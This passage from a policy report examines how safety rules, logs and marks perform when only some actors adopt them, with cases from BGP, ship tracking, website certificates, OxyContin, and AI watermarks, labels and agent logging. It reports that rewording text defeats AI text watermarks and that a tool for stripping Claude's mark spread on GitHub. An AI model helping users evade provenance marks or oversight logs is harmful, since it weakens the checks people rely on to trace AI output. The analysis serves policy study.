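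In DNA synthesis, the share of companies that must adopt screening depends partly on its cost. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with the help of AI. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a new customer who orders once, AI reduces the cost of the check from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%. A company that once needed most of its competitors to screen before it could afford to might now need only a few. Even so, some suppliers see no benefit to themselves in screening, and after about two decades of voluntary measures, the remaining companies still do not join unprompted.

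Displacement can work against a cascade. If adopters turn away customers who dislike the rule, the remaining outsiders share that business. With 100 such customers, ten outsiders would gain ten each on average, while two would gain 50 each. The last outsiders may have the strongest commercial reason to hold out, just when their adoption would be most valuable.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

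Countries face a similar temptation when outsiders share the benefits that adopters create. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce, so each country must find it worthwhile to join and stay. He used two models. In one, the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the conduct of outsiders all depend on one another. In the other, countries interact repeatedly and can punish a defector, but only in ways they would not later want to renegotiate. In both models, such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

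In an invented example, each of 100 countries can cut pollution at a cost of 10 to itself, and each cut is worth 4 to every country, including the one that makes it. No country acts alone, because it would pay 10 to gain 4. Two countries acting together would each gain only 8. Three would each gain 12 and come out ahead by 2.

The three-member treaty is stable. If one member left, the other two would stop cutting, and the country that left would lose its gain of 2. But no fourth country wants to join. As an outsider it gets 12 without paying, while as a member it would get 16 and pay 10, leaving it with 6. If all 100 countries took part, each would be better off by 390, but any one of them would gain more by not cutting while the others did.

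Other versions of the model also produce small groups. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) found in *Stable International Environmental Agreements* that with more than four countries, the only stable agreement has two, three or four members, and their welfare is close to the lowest it would be at any size of agreement. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, modelled countries that suffer unequally from pollution. These differences did not make stable coalitions larger, and they made some previously stable coalitions unstable.

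Large coalitions are possible when there is less to gain. If each cut in the example is worth 0.2 to every country instead of 4, members come out ahead only once 51 countries join, so a treaty with 51 members is stable. But each member then gains only 0.2, and full cooperation would be worth just 10 to each country instead of 390. *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2022) describes a similar pattern, which economists call the paradox of cooperation. When signatories move first and outsiders respond, larger coalitions become stable but improve welfare very little.

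A treaty can also attract members by requiring little of them. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* notes that most fisheries agreements impose weak requirements. It quotes Caldwell's assessment that world fisheries and wildlife would have been much the same without the conservation agreements negotiated before 1970, apart from the one on North Pacific fur seals. Having many signatories may therefore be a sign that a rule requires little, as with the vague codes of Responsible Care.

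These models are probably too pessimistic about people and about treaties. Harrison and Hirshleifer observed that people free-ride much less than traditional theory predicts. Treaties can also change the incentives. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) considers trade restrictions as one way to enforce participation. But the models show, as a count of supporters does not, that adoption spreads by itself if each new member makes the others more eager to join, and stalls if each makes it more comfortable to stay out.

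### Partly secured internet routing

Internet security researchers have studied in detail what a safeguard achieves when only some networks adopt it. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which destinations they can reach and by what route. BGP does not verify these announcements, so a network can draw in other people's traffic by announcing a false route. One safeguard, origin authentication, checks that a network is entitled to announce a particular destination. A more demanding one, path validation, checks the whole route.

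Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, asked how much security path validation would add if every network already had origin authentication. They simulated false route announcements on a September 2012 map of 39,056 networks. With origin authentication alone, at least 60% of networks on average kept using a genuine route during an attack.

A route counts as secure only if every network along it has adopted path validation. If networks adopted at random, 50% adoption would secure only about 6% of routes that pass through four networks, and 80% adoption would secure 41%. This is the repeated-tries calculation in reverse, because the defenders must succeed at every network.

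Adopters also have to keep accepting insecure routes, or they would lose contact with everyone who hasn't adopted. They must then decide what to do when an insecure route is cheaper or shorter than a secure one. An earlier survey had asked 100 network operators how they would rank security, and Lychev and colleagues calculated the best result that each ranking could produce, whichever networks adopted:

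| Where operators rank security | Operators who chose it | Highest possible share using a genuine route |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | about 100% |
| Second, after cost | 20% | 89% |
| Third, after cost and length of route | 41% | 75% |

Under the ranking most popular among the operators who answered, path validation could improve on the 60% baseline by at most 15 points, even with universal adoption. During an attack, an adopter may abandon a secure route for a false one that looks shorter or cheaper.

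More realistic levels of adoption gave smaller gains. When half of all networks adopted, the improvement was about 24 points if they ranked security first, but small if they ranked it second or third. In a similar scenario, the gains for 17 major content providers were at least 26 points with security first, 9.4 with security second and 4 with security third.

It also mattered which networks adopted. Earlier researchers had suggested starting with the largest, best-connected ones. Lychev and colleagues found that if all 13 of these top-tier networks adopted, together with the small networks that depend on them, a fifth of the internet would have the safeguard. Yet unless operators put security first, the adopters' protection would improve by less than 0.2 points. Most networks pay for the routes they use to reach the top tier, so they readily choose a false route that seems cheaper. Starting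 with 13 large second-tier networks, and slightly fewer networks in total, improved protection by about 1 point, which is still tiny but several times the gain.

More adoption could harm some outsiders. If a network switches to a longer secure route, the genuine route through it may become longer than a false one, and a neighbour without the safeguard may then choose the false one. Other outsiders benefit because a network they depend on has stopped using false routes. In the simulations, outsiders benefited more often than they were harmed.

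The results come from a simulation of the 2012 internet with simplified rules for how networks choose routes, though the broad pattern held when the researchers added over half a million possible missing links. They suggest that adoption would be worthwhile if operators put security first when choosing routes. When half of all networks adopted and did so, about 97% of networks kept a genuine route to the adopters during an attack. But operators who put security first may have to use costlier routes and give up revenue, and Lychev and colleagues expected them to do so widely only once most networks had adopted. Early adopters are therefore unlikely to get this level of protection.

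## What do logs and marks reveal when only some operators use them?

Logs, ship transponders and watermarks help people find out what someone did, though they don't stop anyone from doing harm. A missing record can be strong evidence that something is wrong if nearly everyone keeps records, but it means almost nothing if hardly anyone does.

### Calculating what a missing record means

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how this works. Suppose that 1% of the actors in a field are harmful and never log what they do, and that a share a of the other 99% do log. The actors without logs are then all of the harmful ones, plus the harmless ones who don't bother. The chance that an actor without logs is harmful is

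0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − a))

In a field of 10,000 actors, 100 of them harmful, this gives:

| Share of harmless actors who log (a) | Harmless actors without logs | Chance that an actor without logs is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,900 | 1% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 2% |
| 90% | 990 | 9% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 91% |

Whether 90% adoption is enough depends on how a missing log is used. An inspector who randomly visits actors without logs needs about 100 visits to find one harmful actor when nobody logs, 11 when 90% of harmless actors do, and 2 when 99% do, so most of the reduction in visits comes before 90%. But if a bank or a cloud provider refused service to everyone without logs at 90% adoption, ten of every eleven actors it refused would be harmless, so a missing log justifies action against a particular actor only when adoption is close to universal.

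The formula also assumes that harmful actors never keep logs. As missing logs become more suspicious, harmful actors have more reason to keep false or useless ones. If half of them did so, the chance that an actor without logs is harmful would fall from 50% to 34% at 99% adoption, and the other 50 harmful actors would be hidden among 9,801 harmless actors who also kept logs.

Logs also get lost. If 5% of harmless actors' logs never reach the investigator, a cannot exceed 0.95 even when every harmless actor keeps logs, and the chance cannot rise above 17%.

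### Fishing boats without a signal

Many ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Researchers and officials also use these signals to follow fishing fleets. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared AIS signals with satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021 to find out how many vessels the signals miss. The images covered more than 15% of the ocean, an area where over three-quarters of industrial activity at sea takes place.

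The researchers trained neural networks to find vessels in the images and distinguish fishing boats from other ships. They then matched the detections to 53 billion AIS positions. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in the public tracking data. For other vessels, mainly transport and energy vessels, the untracked share was 21% to 30%.

Suppose, as before, that 1% of vessels are harmful and never broadcast. About a quarter of fishing vessels are visible, so the formula gives only a 1.3% chance that a fishing vessel with no signal is harmful, up from 1%. About three-quarters of other ships are visible, so for them a missing signal raises the chance to 3.9%.

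Most missing signals probably have an ordinary explanation. Rules about which vessels must broadcast vary by country and by the vessel's size and activity. Satellites also receive signals poorly in some busy coastal waters, and some governments restrict the data from receivers on land. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, a study of boats that fish with very long lines of hooks, supports this. It found vessels with and without signals in similar places, and no sign of a large hidden fleet in the waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati.

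But Paolo and colleagues also note that the largest recent cases of illegal fishing and forced labour involved fleets that mostly did not use AIS. Both findings can be true, since nearly all untracked boats may be ordinary even if nearly all of the worst offenders are untracked.

A missing signal is more useful to an inspector when combined with other evidence, such as the place and season. From 2017 to 2019, the world's highest density of fishing vessels was west of the Korean Peninsula. Fishing there that had not appeared on earlier maps peaked each May, during China's ban on fishing in its own waters. The radar also found an average of more than 5 untracked fishing vessels a week in the Galápagos Marine Reserve and more than 20 in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park.

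Partial records can also give a false picture of the whole field. Paolo and colleagues found that Asia accounts for 70% of the fishing vessels they detected, although AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia do similar amounts of industrial fishing. In the Mediterranean, radar found fairly similar numbers of vessels in European and African countries' waters, although AIS data had suggested more than ten times as many fishing hours on the European side. A regulator who relied on AIS data would have sent most inspectors to the fleets that were already the most visible.

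The radar also misses some vessels. It detects over 90% of those at least 50 metres long, but only a little over 70% of those 25 metres long. If smaller boats are less likely to broadcast, the true untracked share is higher still. Even so, the satellites provide a count of the actors who keep no records. Most fields lack such a count, and without one nobody can estimate a.

### Why almost every website certificate is in a public log

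Website certificates show how logging can become nearly universal. A certificate is a digital document in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that an encryption key belongs to a website. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for almost any site. In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and obtained a false certificate for Google's sites, and attackers used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

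Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Anyone can add certificates to these logs, but nobody can delete them unnoticed. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed receipt. The website presents this receipt with the certificate, so a visitor's browser can check it immediately.

Authorities had little reason to log every certificate, since a log can expose their mistakes, until browser makers began to require receipts from the logs. Chrome required them from 2015 for one premium class of certificates, and then for all publicly trusted certificates issued after April 2018. Apple introduced a similar rule later that year, and Firefox followed in 2025. Most visitors to a website with an unlogged certificate now see a warning instead of the site, so hardly any authority skips the logs.

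The browsers act as a chokepoint, a supplier that most actors need and that can refuse those who don't comply. A fishing boat, by contrast, still works with its transponder off. The browsers reject all unlogged certificates, so they never have to estimate the chance that one is malicious. When few certificates were logged, this policy would have blocked mostly honest websites. Chrome avoided that by starting with a small class of certificates and exempting existing ones when it extended the rule.

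Logging does not prevent false certificates, and it exposes them only if somebody checks the logs. Google did so in 2015 and found that the certificate authority Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domain without permission. Companies can also use unlogged private certificates on their own networks. On the public web, though, missing records are now rare enough that software can act on them automatically.

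### Marks on AI images

A viewer usually wants to draw the opposite conclusion from a missing mark. An inspector treats a missing log as a possible sign of danger, while a viewer would like to treat a missing AI mark as a sign that a picture is a real photograph. Suppose that half of the pictures someone sees are AI-made, and that a share w of those carry a mark the viewer can detect. If no real photograph carries one, the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made is

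(1 − w) / (2 − w)

The chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made is 9% when w is 0.9 and 1% when w is 0.99. In practice w has been much lower. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them. Only 8% had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. If all 50 generators made equal numbers of pictures, w would be 0.38 for machine-readable marks, and an unmarked picture would have a 38% chance of being AI-made.

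Even a high average would give little protection against deliberate deception, because people who want to pass off fakes as photographs will choose generators that don't mark their output.

The audit measured voluntary practice, because the EU's marking duty had not yet begun. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, many providers want to offer customers pictures with no sign of AI, but large developers have a reason to mark output, since models can get worse when trained on AI-made material and marks help developers filter it out. Marks stored in metadata (descriptive information in the picture's file) can also be lost after a picture leaves the generator, because social media platforms often strip metadata and screenshots don't copy it.

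Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to make their output machine-readably marked and detectable as AI-made. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and the duty to make detection tools work together starts on 2 February 2027. The marking duty has therefore applied to older systems for only a few days, but the 2025 audit may already be out of date. Repeating that audit would be the best early test of the law.

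Unlike some of the Act's other duties, this one has no exemption for open-source systems. But it applies to systems, such as apps or websites, not to the models inside them. A developer who publishes only a model's weights has no duty under Article 50 to build in a mark, and people who run the model on their own computers may never use a system that has one.

### Who signed the marking code?

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, separate from its 2025 code for general-purpose models. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The European Commission's list has since grown to 95 signatures on the section for providers and 192 on the section for businesses that use generative AI. Some organisations signed both.

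The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI output carries a mark. Signatories to the second section include the jeweller Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania, while a handful of companies on the first list, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, probably produce far more AI text and images than all the others combined. xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but the law still applies to them if they serve the EU market.

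Signatories also differ in how much they mark. Anthropic marks text from new versions of its model Claude worldwide because, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned in October to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only for users in the EU. Business customers who connect to OpenAI's models directly can turn marking on, but it is off by default.

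An American who asks both companies' models for an essay may therefore get marked text from one and unmarked text from the other, although both signed the code. OpenAI has a reasonable case for caution. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company says that starting in one region lets it learn from real use.

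### What a missing text watermark means

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from several plausible candidates. It usually uses a random number to choose. With a watermark like Claude's, it uses a secret key and the preceding words instead. The text still reads normally, but a detector with the same key can check whether the choices match the key more often than they would by chance.

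Longer passages contain more word choices, so their marks are easier to detect. In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, the detector found the mark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of passages of 400 tokens. OpenAI set the detector so that it would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. Rijo reports that detection fell to 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words.

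Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, half of them AI-written. If every AI passage originally carried OpenAI's mark, the detector would miss 100 of the 500, and a passage with no detected mark would have a 17% chance of being AI-written. If only half of the AI passages came from a provider that marks its text, the chance would be 38%. That is down from 50% before the check, so the missing mark would be only weak evidence of human writing.

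Each company also has its own key, so the teacher would need a separate detector for each. More detectors produce more false alarms. If ten detectors each flag 1% of human-written passages and their errors are independent, nearly 10% of those passages will set off at least one.

A mark that is present can also be hard to interpret. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark can appear on text that Claude only proofread, while a publisher may lawfully print an entirely AI-written article without a visible label. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the visible-label duty for text generally covers only published text that informs the public on certain topics of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it. Anthropic says that light proofreading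 may leave too few of Claude's own word choices for the watermark to be detectable. The watermark can show that Claude was probably involved, but it cannot show that a person or another company's model wrote a text.

### Did users move to unmarked models?

Claude's watermark caused an unusually public reaction. Within days, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions because of it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, four people told Business Insider they had cancelled. One, who worked in public policy, was switching to the coding tool Cursor and to xAI's Grok. He worried that his own writing would carry the mark even if Claude had only translated it or corrected the spelling.

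This is evidence that some people moved, but nobody has measured how many. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement, but it had an interest in saying so and only a few days of data. Gizmodo noted that people regularly announce on X that they are leaving AI companies, and that some at the time were citing an unrelated newspaper article as their reason. Even if everyone who posted really left, a few dozen people would be a tiny share of Claude's users.

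Others may have kept using Claude and tried to remove the mark, which would be circumvention. A tool advertised as removing it received over 10,000 stars, which are like bookmarks, within a week on the software-sharing site GitHub. There was no published evidence that the tool worked, and people can star a tool without using it.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, blame the angry reaction on a lack of outside checks, which left users unable to test Anthropic's assurances and led them to assume the worst. This probably explains some of the reaction, such as the fear that the mark identifies individual users, but not all of it. Some users told Business Insider that they didn't want clients or teachers to discover that AI had done the work. Proof that the watermark works as advertised would give those users more reason to leave.

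### What outsiders can verify

Nemecek and colleagues sorted the disputed claims by the evidence needed to settle them. One of Anthropic's assurances is that the mark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Outsiders can check this on Claude itself, and so far it has held up.

For other claims, they could test only Google's SynthID-Text, the published method on which Claude's watermark is based. They ran it on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had each answer 500 questions and solve 364 programming problems, with and without the mark. They produced a second set of unmarked answers with different random numbers to measure how much answers vary without the mark. On ordinary prose, the mark made no more difference than changing the random numbers.

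Many users had complained that a watermark would damage code. On Gemma, 61.8% of watermarked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of watermarked programs passed, against 63.8% of unmarked ones, a small but real loss. Detecting the watermark was a larger problem. Code often has only one correct next word, and between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The detector did barely better than chance on code. On prose, it found the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. OpenAI reported much higher rates for its own method, though with different texts and models.

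These results don't show how well Claude's mark works, because Anthropic may use different settings. A company could switch off its watermark wherever the next word is too predictable, and outsiders would not know where or how often it did so. So even if every provider complied with the law, the lack of a mark on a piece of code might not be evidence that a person wrote it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check how it assigns its secret watermark keys. Anthropic says that its watermark contains no information about users, but a provider that gave each customer a different key could still trace a text to a customer by finding the key that matched. Nemecek and colleagues don't accuse anyone of this, but they argue that neither Anthropic nor its critics can show whether it happens until an independent auditor inspects the keys. They also want providers to publish samples with and without the watermark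 and to offer a common way to submit a text to every provider's detector. The common submission system would do the most to make a missing watermark informative, because a single search would cover all the providers that use watermarks.

### Do labels make unlabelled items look real?

Most people will never run a detector. They see only labels, and may assume that anything without one is genuine. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues described an "implied truth effect" in experiments with news headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people found the headlines without warnings more believable, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

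Fact-checkers put warnings on doubtful claims, whereas AI labels only show how a picture or text was made. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether AI labels have a similar side effect. In a survey experiment, 1,354 people judged whether news posts were true. Each post made a true or false claim and had an AI-made or human-made picture.

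The labels reduced belief in false claims that had AI-made pictures, as legislators hope. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI pictures. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim. This mistake would continue even if every AI company marked everything, because a real photograph with a false caption correctly carries no AI label. Partial adoption adds a second mistake, which is to take unlabelled AI pictures for human-made ones.

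Other studies suggest that context matters. The EEG paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they believed the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing, and a partly labelled feed is also such a mix.

Results for text are less consistent. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found, in a representative sample of British adults, that an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. It also cites earlier experiments that found no significant effect on credibility or quality. Labels may also change beliefs more than behaviour. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels that gave only a post's AI origin had little effect on people's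 intention to engage with it. Labels that warned of possible harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

One remedy is to mark genuine items too. When Pennycook and colleagues added a "verified" label to some true headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared, because people no longer took a missing warning as a sign of approval. The C2PA standard attaches a signed record of origin to a file, so a camera can certify a photograph just as an AI company can certify a generated image. But a missing record would mean little until most photographs carried one and platforms stopped removing them.

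### Logs for AI systems and agents

The EU's logging duty for high-risk AI systems starts in December 2027 for those used in listed areas such as hiring and education, and in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. Providers, and the businesses that use their systems, must then keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Investigators may have no logs to examine if an accident or fraud comes to light later than that.

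Most AI agents fall outside this duty. An agent that writes software, books travel or searches the web is not high-risk unless someone uses it for a purpose on the Act's list. The Act also places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so nobody has to log what an open-weight model does on a hobbyist's computer. Many companies keep logs anyway, to bill customers and find faults, but they decide what to record and when to delete it.

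For agents in general, then, a missing log will not be suspicious. If only 10% of harmless operators kept logs that an investigator could obtain, the chance that an operator without them was harmful would be 1.1%, barely above the starting 1%. A missing log will be suspicious among high-risk systems, because everyone in that group will have to keep logs by law. That depends on agreement about which systems are high-risk. In New York, most employers that answered a survey about the hiring-audit law said it didn't apply to them, and a company without logs could similarly argue that its system was never high-risk.

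Missing AI logs are also much harder to notice than missing ship broadcasts or website certificates. Anyone with a receiver can notice that a ship is not broadcasting, and a browser checks a website's certificate before it loads the page. An AI company keeps its logs on its own servers, so an official learns that they are missing only after asking for them, probably after something has gone wrong. A website that an agent visits cannot tell whether anyone is logging the agent's actions. An agent could in principle present a signed receipt, as a website presents a certificate, but the AI Act doesn't require one.

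If an incident involves agents at five operators, and each has an independent 80% chance of having kept usable logs, investigators can reconstruct the whole sequence only 33% of the time. If each operator's chance rises to 95%, they can do so 77% of the time. With a single operator, the same improvement would raise their chances only from 80% to 95%.

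## Can a partial rule be worse than none?

A rule that loses much of its coverage usually still does some good. It does harm overall only if the activity that moves becomes dangerous enough to outweigh what the rule prevents. Suppose a rule removes one unit of activity among adopters. A share L, the leakage rate, reappears among outsiders, and each displaced unit does h times as much harm as before. Total harm then changes by

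L × h − 1

and rises when L × h is greater than 1. If half of the activity reappears elsewhere, it must become more than twice as harmful for the rule to backfire. If only a tenth reappears, it must become more than ten times as harmful.

Carbon pricing is well below this line. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so h is 1. With the 14% leakage that models predict on average, L × h is 0.14.

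Screening the users of an AI service could instead increase total harm. In the earlier invented example, 140 of 200 dangerous users left for a service that did not screen users. Suppose the check stops the other 60 completely, so L is 0.7. Suppose also that the original service refused half of all dangerous requests, while the new one refuses none, so h is 2. L × h is then 1.4. If the 200 users previously caused 200 units of harm, the 140 who left now cause 280, even though harm through the original service has fallen to zero.

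Many safety rules aim to make an activity safer, not to remove it. If a share m of the activity leaves, and the rule makes the rest safer by a fraction g, total harm rises when

m × (h − 1) > (1 − m) × g

For example, if 10% of the activity leaves and becomes three times as harmful, the rule must cut the harm from the remaining 90% by at least 22% to keep total harm from rising.

These conditions cover only the harm from the activity itself. A partial rule can also cause harm by misleading people, for example when labels on some AI pictures make unlabelled fakes look real.

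### When OxyContin became harder to crush

The most closely studied measure that may have backfired is the redesign of OxyContin during the American opioid crisis. OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, sold as pills that release the drug over 12 hours. Many people who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with a version that was hard to crush. The redesign was not a law, but it resembled a safety rule that only one company followed. Other companies still sold oxycodone pills that were easy to crush, and heroin was available in much of the country.

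Between 2010 and 2014, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%, while heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. To test whether the redesign had caused this rise, *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. Misuse ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pills led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common.

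Before 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse was almost unrelated to its rate of heroin deaths. From 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in the states with more misuse. There were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point by which the redesign reduced misuse. Alpert and colleagues calculated that the redesign could explain up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013, but that figure requires extrapolating to a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse. They found no fall in total overdose deaths, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest change.

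*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) used monthly data to look for when each trend changed. Heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, one month after the switch. Nationally, the researchers could not rule out that each opioid death the new pills prevented was replaced by a heroin death, which would put L × h at about 1.

The national result combines states with different outcomes. Evans and colleagues sorted the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone use and heroin deaths had been high or low before the redesign. Growth in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids slowed in three of the groups, but not in the fourth, where both drugs had been common. The redesign may therefore have saved lives where heroin was scarce but not where it was easy to find, although the benefit looked less certain when the researchers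 added data from 2013 onwards.

### How many people had to switch?

Evans and colleagues also estimated that 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. On these figures h is about 3.3, so deaths rise if more than 30% of the people who give up the pills turn to heroin. Suppose 1,000 people give up the pills, which prevents 1.5 deaths a year. If 200 of them turn to heroin, one dies each year and total deaths fall, but if 400 do, two die each year and total deaths rise.

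Alpert and colleagues cite a survey by Cicero and Ellis of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had switched to heroin. Only 3% had stopped misusing drugs. So for every 100 users surveyed, about 36 had given up OxyContin and about 23 of those had moved to heroin, which makes L 0.64 and L × h about 2.1.

That figure is probably too high. People who turned to heroin may have been more likely than others to enter treatment. Those who crushed OxyContin were probably also in more danger than the average person misusing painkillers, so switching to heroin would have raised their risk by less than a factor of 3.3.

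The alternative can also become more dangerous after people switch to it. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2020) extended the comparison of states to 2017. By then, dealers were mixing heroin with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong. Powell and Pacula estimated that the redesign added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling that year's death rate.

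Deaths involving both cocaine and synthetic opioids also rose more in the states where OxyContin misuse had been common. Some of the victims may never have misused OxyContin, so counting only the people who switched from it would miss them.

The 2017 estimate is another extrapolation to a country with no OxyContin misuse. It implies that overdose deaths would have gradually declined without the redesign. Powell and Pacula acknowledge that this may be an artefact of extrapolating too far.

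The redesign might still save lives eventually if fewer people start misusing opioids. Evans and colleagues put the long-run benefit at perhaps 120 fewer deaths a year. But in the states most affected, Powell and Pacula found no sign by 2017 that fewer people were entering treatment for the first time.

### Did people move to heroin or to other pills?

Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, dispute the link to heroin. They used sales records, released after a court order, that separate OxyContin from other oxycodone. OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for strength, whereas earlier researchers had assumed it dominated the market.

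Zhang and Guth compared 379 metropolitan areas and estimated that generic oxycodone replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales where OxyContin misuse had been high. They found that the redesign had no overall effect on deaths from heroin or other opioids, though heroin deaths later rose in areas where generic oxycodone had been common. When they left generics out of the analysis, OxyContin appeared to predict heroin deaths, as it had in earlier studies.

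On this account, L is about 0.68, and h is close to 1 because the drug is the same. The redesign would have done a little good, perhaps too little to show up in the death statistics.

The weakest part of this analysis is its measure of generic oxycodone misuse, because the national drug survey had no direct question about it. Zhang and Guth relied on answers about Percocet and two similar brands, arguing that many people call generic pills "Percs". Misuse of OxyContin and of generics also tended to be high in the same places, so an error in measuring either could lead to the effects of one being attributed to the other. Alpert and colleagues had allowed for painkiller misuse in general and still found that heroin deaths tracked OxyContin misuse, but they did not separate generic oxycodone from other painkillers.

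A study of West Virginia suggests a different explanation, that the wider fall in opioid supply mattered more than the change to one brand. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, tested which date best fitted the state's shift from prescription to illicit opioid deaths. The third quarter of 2011, when total shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone pills peaked, fitted better than the date of the redesign, though a better fit in one state does not establish the cause.

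Extending a rule to more suppliers can make displacement more harmful if the remaining alternatives are more dangerous. Suppose a restriction on one brand sends 70% of its users to equally dangerous generic pills, so L × h is 0.7. A restriction on all pills might send only 40% of users elsewhere, but the main alternative left would be heroin. With h at 3.3, L × h would be 1.3. Evans and colleagues found some evidence of this in Florida, where a crackdown on clinics that sold opioids freely may have pushed more people to heroin from late 2011.

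The studies consistently show that the redesign reduced OxyContin misuse, but none found a clear fall in overdose deaths nationwide. The evidence that the redesign caused most of the heroin epidemic is much weaker.

### How a weak standard can reduce safety

A partial rule can also backfire without any customers moving, if it lets one company leave the safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company building an application for clinical notes.

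The model has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in performance and safety.
3. The specialist improves on what it receives and sells the product.
4. The two companies share the revenue in fixed proportions.

Either company can also decide not to take part, in which case neither earns anything.

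In the simplest example, revenue equals the product's performance plus its safety, and the companies split it equally. Each company's cost is the square of what it adds to performance plus the square of what it adds to safety. Without a rule, each adds 0.25 units of safety, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's final safety is 0.5.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to meet a safety level of 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The developer now knows that if it adds no safety, the specialist must supply the full 0.4. The developer would then lose 0.05 in revenue because the product is less safe, but save 0.0625 in costs. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

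The results for several rules, worked out from the same example, are:

| Minimum safety required | Developer's contribution to safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 from the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.6 from the specialist | 0 | 0.6 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

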